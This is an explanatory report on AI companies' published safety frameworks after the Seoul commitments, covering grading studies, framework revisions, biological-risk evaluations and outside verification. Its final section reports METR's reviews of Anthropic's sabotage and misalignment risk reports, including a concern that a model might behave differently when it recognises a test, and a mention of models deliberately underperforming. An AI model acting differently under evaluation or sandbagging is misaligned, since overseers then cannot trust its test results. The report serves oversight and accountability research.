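| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Published at about that time | |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Draft only | Final version, August 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | No full framework | |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI | No general framework | |
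| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | Missing | |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required little new from them. Five companies published finished frameworks in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline worked. The March edition of METR's comparison (2025) links to several of these, including Meta's and Cohere's.

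xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it replaced on 20 August 2025, more than six months later. According to Stelling and colleagues, the final version was weaker in several places. In the draft, xAI committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify", and the draft's specific capability thresholds disappeared.

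The August version was still xAI's current framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index also confirms that Mistral AI and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had still published nothing by then. Zhipu's chief executive showed concern about the risks by signing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, but the statement doesn't explain what Zhipu itself will do.

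In early 2026, Stelling and colleagues listed the same two companies and the other four as lacking frameworks. Two of those four, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined only days before the February 2025 deadline, which excuses their missing it but not their still having no framework a year later.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. According to METR's index of policies, as of December 2025 IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre. Models small enough to run on such devices are unlikely to be the "frontier AI" that the Seoul commitments cover.

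### What do the frameworks have in common?

In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
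| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All twelve companies included the least demanding elements. The thresholds and the two halting conditions are more important here because they correspond to the main promises in the Seoul text. Only Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included all three, and these six also included all nine elements.

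The last row of the table affects all the others. A company that tests a model carelessly, for example without the tools a real attacker would use, may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold. Five of the twelve frameworks include no stated intention to guard against this.

Most of the companies' frameworks cover the same dangers. METR found that the most common were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

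Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms are already common, but they aren't the catastrophes that the other companies focus on. Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves, because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Because the Seoul text didn't define "severe risks", Cohere could publish this framework on time and claim to have kept its promise.

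### Do they contain what the Seoul text asked for?

METR's table records whether a framework includes an element, not how good that element is. Nine frameworks have thresholds, but all twelve companies scored below 25% when Stelling and colleagues assessed how well each company defines the level of risk it will accept.

OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But this definition doesn't specify which test result would show that a model could cause such harm. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between most of OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests.

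Meta's 2026 framework gives more detail about its tests for cyberattacks than about its tests for chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives a model a set of simple hacking challenges. A model that scores below a fixed level counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and one that does better moves on to harder challenges. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta lists the kinds of test it will use but gives no benchmark or passing score. Readers therefore can't follow how Meta judges the risk from these weapons, which could kill far more people than cyberattacks.

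Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds harder to test. Version 2.0 of its framework included a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling. The pace of research is hard to measure in either case, but under version 2.0 someone who disagreed with Google could at least have argued about whether it had doubled.

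The Seoul text also calls for reasons and examples. Meta does this best, describing scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a small group with little training learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta also says it includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. Stelling and colleagues credit only Meta and xAI with publishing concrete scenarios or the steps that lead to harm. No company published estimates of each scenario's likelihood or severity.

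Companies explain what they leave out even less often. Stelling and colleagues gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 more than 10% for this. Cohere scored 10% or less, although it did give an explanation. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored 10% or less.

The Seoul text required companies only to explain the role of outsiders, and their answers vary widely. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise without committing to an audit. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

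### How did independent graders score them?

Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the original sixteen signatories on their promises. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment publicly, among them Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

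Six original signatories don't appear among METR's twelve: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They are probably the six that failed. If so, four companies, including Meta and xAI, published something and still fell short. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

A letter grade like this reflects both whether a company published a framework and how good the framework was. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded only the twelve companies with frameworks, so their scores reflect only quality. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores.

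A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage is exemplary. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all four. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so there is no figure for how often two people scoring independently would have agreed, unlike for Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. But readers can look up the passage behind each score.

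The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to a panel of seven academics and policy specialists. The panel graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. In each area, members with relevant expertise awarded letter grades, using their own judgement about what mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety framework grade |
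|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google | 20% | C |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The scores in the middle column are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have managed danger for decades. As a fairer target, Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Defining an acceptable level of risk from AI may well require new science, but appointing a risk officer or a board committee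 doesn't, so the governance gap is hard to excuse.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). For example, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Leading developers could copy these measures. But a company with less capable models may find strict promises easier to make because it doesn't expect to have to act on them. G42's third place also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses.

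### Where do the graders disagree?

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top and that no company deserves a high mark. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point out of a hundred ahead of Google, mainly because Meta commits to more detail on how harm could occur and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute put Google ahead. The one-point lead is too small to mean much, and the two groups also judged different versions, because both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, after the first study and before the second.

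The second set of grades isn't fully independent of the first either. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, although its own panel chose the grades. Agreement between the two sets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been produced separately.

Zhipu received a D- even though it has no safety framework. The panel gave it some credit for signing general safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team, and the institute says the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Mistral AI also signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework, but it received an F. xAI published a framework and scored only slightly higher than Zhipu. These grades are less useful than a plain yes or no for checking whether a company kept its Seoul promise.

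In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had fully implemented most of the measures in their frameworks. OpenAI and Google reported that implementation was still in progress, more than a year after the deadline. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has responded to calls for firmer thresholds by arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. That argument has strongly influenced how companies revise their frameworks.

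### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

According to AGORA's copy of the text, the Seoul signatories promised to explain changes of approach through "public updates". OpenAI was the first leading developer to make a major revision after the deadline, replacing the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's revised framework no longer tracked persuasion as a risk. OpenAI would instead handle it through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, or even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

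The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still bars the sale of a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But it no longer gives a named level that the remaining risk must stay below, so OpenAI now decides what is sufficient.

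The clause about rivals is a more serious loosening, because it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company in the market. But when OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to confirm that the risks had really changed before adjusting its requirements, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If OpenAI keeps that promise, outsiders will at least know when it has used the clause.

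In the announcement, OpenAI also said it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and makes decisions. These reasons explain the direction of the revision better than they explain the loss of each commitment. In the beta version, for example, OpenAI admitted that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a programme of work for finding new ones. Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the new version.

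Both versions were public, so a determined reader could find the differences. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* links to both and praises the new version for its clearer structure and for covering the risks of models that OpenAI uses internally. But it also points out that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment", which would have been a hard conclusion to reach from the announcement alone.

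### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Version 2.2 (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That commitment applied whatever Anthropic's competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and only under conditions that depend on competitors.

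Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. That was an exception, but in version 3.0 competitors' behaviour became central to whether Anthropic would pause at all.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do itself. It also adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

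The argument has some force, since a pause by one company wouldn't stop the others. But that was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Every other company can also make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

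Anthropic was unusually open about the revision, though. It announced the change, published its reasons at length and included a log of changes going back to the first version. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other companies for unexplained changes, cite the revision as evidence that a company can revise its framework openly. METR's *Published company policies* lists all nine versions, so anyone can compare the old promise with the new one.

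Keeping up with revisions is becoming harder, however. Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026, and even small revisions can matter. In May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote so that one of Anthropic's security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees trying to steal a model. Anthropic's public log made the change easy to find but described it as minor, which readers had to judge for themselves. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

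Version 3.0 also shows a weakness in the Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV's promise to stop makes no exception for what competitors do, so it is hard to reconcile with a pause that depends on them. But the commitments let companies change their approach, so Anthropic can argue that it complied by publishing its reasons, even though it withdrew the part of its framework that mattered most to many readers.

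Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review a model's risks. Version 3.0 instead refers to the "appropriate governance function". It also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they add that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening what it does in private.

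### Why is publication easier to confirm than compliance?

Anyone can check online whether a company published a framework, and an archived copy shows roughly when it appeared. The only difficult cases are those like IBM's and Samsung's, where people can disagree about whether a document counts as a framework.

Suppose Norvale, an invented company, publishes a framework with this promise: "If a model can give a beginner significant help in making a pathogen, we will stop developing it until we have adequate safeguards." Two years later, Norvale is still developing models. It may never have built one that reached the threshold, or it may have built one and added good safeguards. It may also have tested badly and missed the danger, or noticed the danger and carried on. Outsiders couldn't tell these four cases apart without the test results for models Norvale hasn't released, a record of who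 judged the results and on what grounds, and evidence that the safeguards worked.

Published frameworks also leave room for judgement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. The framework allows them to overrule the group and doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when they do.

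The clearest test so far came from xAI's abandoned draft, which set specific thresholds for hacking ability. Outsiders could compare these with the results for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the thresholds. xAI hadn't broken a final commitment, since the document was still a draft, and it removed those thresholds from the final version it published in August.

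## Can the published information be compared across companies?

Readers can roughly compare what companies conclude about a danger, but seldom the test results behind those conclusions. The newest model reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google date from October and November 2026. All three address how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, which makes that question a good test case for comparison.

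### One question, three reports

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) dates from October.

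OpenAI also gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator, access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), an exam of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. The OpenAI column below uses that score.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Comparable? |
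|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Research exercise with a 16-hour limit | VCT, run by SecureBio | Assessments against Google's own capability levels | No |
| Score | At most 3 out of 10 for feasibility | About 61% | – | No |
| Human baseline | An estimated 15 working days without the model | 21.6% for experts | – | No |
| Version tested | Mythos 5.2 | Early pre-release variant | – | Partly |
| Safeguards | Looser than in Fable 5.2 | Biological classifiers off | – | Partly |
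| Conclusion | CB-2 threshold not reached | High | – | Roughly |

A dash marks a cell left open here, not information that Google withheld.

The scores in the table aren't in the same units. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes Anthropic's account of its exercise. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and fourteen in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

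The same exercise suggests both that the model saves its users weeks of work and that the resulting plans are poor. Comparing a single Anthropic figure with OpenAI's 61% therefore requires choosing between those findings. The 15 days is also an estimate by graders, while the VCT baseline comes from experts who took the test.

The conclusions are easier to compare. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also concerns people with basic technical training. OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 also concerns experts, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains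 that it depends on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, and it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both companies therefore place their newest flagship between a lower and an upper level, and these levels mean roughly the same thing at each company. They aren't identical, though. For example, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021, while Anthropic's definition of CB-1 has no fixed date.

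Google's levels are harder to match with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), they mark the point at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations", which resembles the other two companies' approach. But Google assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could therefore reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

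Google's section on these risks runs to about 12 pages, with headings for threat modelling, fixed question sets, outside testing and the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms. Most of these subjects also appear in the other companies' reports. Common headings make the reports easier to search, but results under the same heading are not necessarily equivalent.

The fairest comparison of scores comes from SecureBio, because it tests several companies' models itself. On its chart of VCT results, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra score between about 59% and 62%, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio gave them all the same exam, ran it at least ten times and treated refusals the same way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models therefore seem about equally good at this exam, with scores nearly three times as high as the experts'. This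 doesn't establish how Mythos 5.2 would do, since Opus 5.5 is a different model.

The published virology scores don't reliably show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. Anthropic listed VCT among its own tests in the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, and in September it reported 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 on its virology exam. That is three points below SecureBio's 61% for OpenAI, but Anthropic's own update to the exam shifted scores by about as much, so the gap could easily come from the software that runs the questions. The human baselines also differ by half a point.

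### Why don't the results line up?

The published results are hard to compare, most obviously because companies ask their models to do different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, it develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. The third test, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

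A model that can predict the results of experiments might help a researcher decide which ones to run, and one that can operate a laboratory might reduce the need for trained staff. But neither test's results can be converted into Anthropic's feasibility scores, and there is no common scale for predicting an experiment and planning one.

Some of the tests are also private. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Keeping the results private prevents models from memorising them, but it also prevents Google from running Bio-Probe on Gemini and reporting a comparable score. The test will lose some of its value once the academics publish.

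The test also covers only 21 results. If OpenAI scored each one as right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 70% could easily score ten percentage points higher or lower by chance. OpenAI rightly calls the test exploratory, and it wouldn't be a sound basis for ranking companies even if two of them published scores.

Safeguards can change a result far more than the choice of test does. SecureBio asked variants of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them with the classifiers still off. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

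All of these figures describe one model over a few weeks. A reader who saw only one of the refusal rates could think GPT-6.2 Astra reckless (at 2.1%) or very cautious (at 100%), yet the variants' VCT scores stayed within about three points of one another. A refusal rate from one company and a knowledge score from another therefore measure almost unrelated things, although both might appear under the heading "biological risk".

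Refusals can also distort the knowledge scores. Suppose a model gets 54 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and refuses the other 10. It scores 54% if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers and 60% if the tester leaves them out. SecureBio leaves them out because it wants to measure what the model knows, but it warns that such scores don't describe the help an ordinary user would get. Both methods are defensible, but if two companies used different ones, their scores in this example would differ by six points even if their models gave identical answers.

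Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full abilities. This work, called "elicitation", includes giving the model suitable tools, enough time and well-chosen instructions. Teams in Anthropic's exercise reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. The same model might have produced better plans with smoother software.

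OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio kept control of the test method. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report. It is difficult to judge from a score whether that was enough time, since a low score can mean a weak model or a hurried test. A company that works hard to find its model's dangerous abilities will also report higher scores than one that doesn't. Ranking companies by score would therefore make the careful company look worse and give companies a reason to test less thoroughly.

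Even when the scores are known, outsiders may not know what result would cross a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. If the graders had given one plan 5 out of 10, or estimated 40 working days instead of 15, outsiders wouldn't know whether the conclusion would have been different. Two companies could look at identical results and disagree about whether the model reached the threshold without either making an error.

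Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Even Anthropic's own verdicts from July and November may therefore be based on slightly different thresholds.

The tests also change, sometimes after a company has published its report. On 22 September OpenAI noted in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can use these to compare later models with GPT-6 Astra, but anyone who copied the figures on release day would have missed the new results.

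### What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure?

Because test scores are hard to compare, some outsiders compare how much companies disclose instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists companies' tests side by side and notes which details of its methods each company disclosed. For cyberattacks, one entry lists eight challenges covering four skills, along with the testing environment and performance baselines. Another gives less detail, mentioning only threat modelling and how the company constructed its challenges.

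The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, does this on a larger scale. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators and adds up the points. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Some companies prepare their own reports for the index, and the researchers collect public information about the others.

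Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. It covers 13 companies, whose average score is just over 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored lowest, with 14 each. The three companies in the worked comparison ranked in the middle: Anthropic with 46, Google with 41 and OpenAI with 35.

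Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. The voluntary commitments ask for little or nothing in most of these areas. A company could report its biological tests thoroughly and still lose dozens of points for leaving out its data sources.

The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell in the third edition. Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress has deteriorated, but the fall may partly reflect changes to the indicators and the list of companies. For the third edition, they changed many of the indicators, adding some on data acquisition and on monitoring after release. Newcomers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored poorly, and several high scorers from 2024 dropped out.

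Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell much less, from about 55 to 49. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral AI from 55 to 18. Without IBM, the average for the other eight fell from 54 to under 44. There was probably a real decline among the companies scored in both editions, but it was well short of the 17-point drop in the headline average, and tougher indicators may explain part of it.

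The index also can't show which company disclosed the most about the dangers of its models, because it gives an indicator on energy use the same weight as one on severe risks, and a company with modest models can earn nearly full marks. IBM's score of 95 is a real achievement in openness, but it doesn't mean that IBM has given the public better evidence about biological weapons than Anthropic has.

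### Would a common format help?

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard leaves the choice of test to the developer and asks for information under six headings:

- what the test measures and how that relates to a real threat
- how the developer built and scored it
- which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation
- the results, including how much they vary between runs
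- how people, or some other baseline, perform on the same test
- what the developer concludes from the results

STREAM also asks developers to state which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about CB-2. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, so companies don't have to design their own.

If all three companies filled it in, readers would have to guess much less about safeguards, versions and refusals. The scores for Bio-Probe and Anthropic's team exercise would still not be comparable, but readers would know why.

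Adoption of such standards is easiest to see among outside testers. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra reviews its own work against that standard. Even the short public summary gives the safeguard settings, the treatment of refusals, the minimum number of runs and the expert baseline. For companies, METR (2025) released into the public domain a template for a whole safety framework, with headings for the quality of evaluations, the resources behind them and the contents of model reports. The template is wider in scope than STREAM, but companies are meant to adapt it, so two companies could both use it and still choose different tests and thresholds.

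Critics of fixed formats worry that they become outdated quickly, and recent history partly supports them. VCT was recently a hard exam for models, but GPT-6.2 Astra now scores nearly three times as high as experts. A gain of another point or two is little evidence of whether a model could replace a team of specialists, which is the harder question under CB-2. SecureBio has already produced a second version that is more resistant to shortcuts. The transparency index's indicators had to be rewritten after only two editions, which made its scores harder to compare over time.

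A standard that required every company to report VCT would therefore have become outdated. STREAM avoids most of this problem because it standardises how companies describe their tests rather than which tests they run.

The complaint that formats reward form-filling is harder to answer. A company would gain points on an index that counts disclosures for fully reporting a worthless test. The OECD's questionnaires show that an organisation can easily describe a policy without revealing whether it works. Filling in a form also takes time that a small safety team might prefer to spend on testing.

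Reporting STREAM's basic items takes little work, because a company that ran its test competently already has the details. A completed form also makes a bad test easier to spot, since readers can see, for example, that it consisted of 12 easy questions and a single run.

Agreeing on the tests themselves carries a greater risk. If every company had to publish its score on the same public test, each would have a reason to train its models for that test, which would make the score a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). An outside body can reduce that risk by keeping the questions private and running the test on every company's models. Companies could then report results from one or two of these shared tests alongside results from their own.

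When a shared test is no longer useful, the tester can help keep results comparable by running the old test and its replacement on the same model. SecureBio did this with VCT and its successor, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. Matching scores from one model aren't enough to show that the two tests are equally hard for every model. Running both on several companies' models would show whether the change affected how they rank.

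## Can anyone outside a company check what it reports?

A common format would make reports easier to compare but would not ensure that they are accurate. Outsiders can easily confirm that a company published a document, and they can sometimes repeat a test. They can rarely tell whether a company followed its own procedures unless it shows them its internal records. None of the three sets of commitments requires companies to do so. The best voluntary substitute so far is Anthropic's practice of showing METR its risk reports, including passages withheld from the public, and letting METR publish a critique.

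### What would count as proof?

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | The card, and a copy that someone else saved and dated | Anyone with internet access |
| A test gave the stated result | Anthropic summarised an internal survey in its February 2026 risk report | The individual answers | Anyone to whom Anthropic gives the answers |
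| The company followed its stated process | Anthropic runs filters against help with biological weapons | Internal records of when and where the filters ran | Staff, or an outsider with access to those records |

Outsiders often can't repeat a safety test because they lack the questions or the version of the model that the company tested. Repeating a survey would produce new answers, so someone has to check the original ones. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but a reader who saw only the total would have had no reason to suspect it.

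Anthropic's bioweapon filters are a more serious case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not cover some of the company's traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August risk report. A customer who tested the ordinary product during those eleven months could have found the filters working and wrongly concluded that they covered all of Anthropic's traffic.

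### Why did the commitments come without a checker?

The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts don't appoint anyone to audit what companies publish, though the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, says companies should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". None of the texts created a register of reports due, so nobody keeps an official list of the missing ones. They also don't require a company to keep the raw results behind a published figure or show them to anyone.

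These gaps exist partly because the promises are vague. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and whoever kept a register would need to know which releases require a report. The governments may also have expected legislation to fill the gaps.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove" cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants outsiders to focus on producing new evidence instead of auditing existing claims. That makes sense for a broad conclusion such as "the risk is low", but the survey count and the coverage of the filters were specific claims, and an ordinary audit could have caught the errors in both.

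By late 2026 companies had started to promise outside checks separately from the earlier commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories of a newer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### What did METR find in Anthropic's risk reports?

The practice began with a pilot in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR published four more reviews in 2026.

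| Review published | Subject | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| 8 May | Automated research, in the February report | The report and non-public materials | Risk very low, but the report's evidence didn't establish this |
| 20 October | Misalignment, in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, but the report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
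| 5 November | Automated research, in the August report | A private version and extensive other data | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the chance that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's full review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but worried that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

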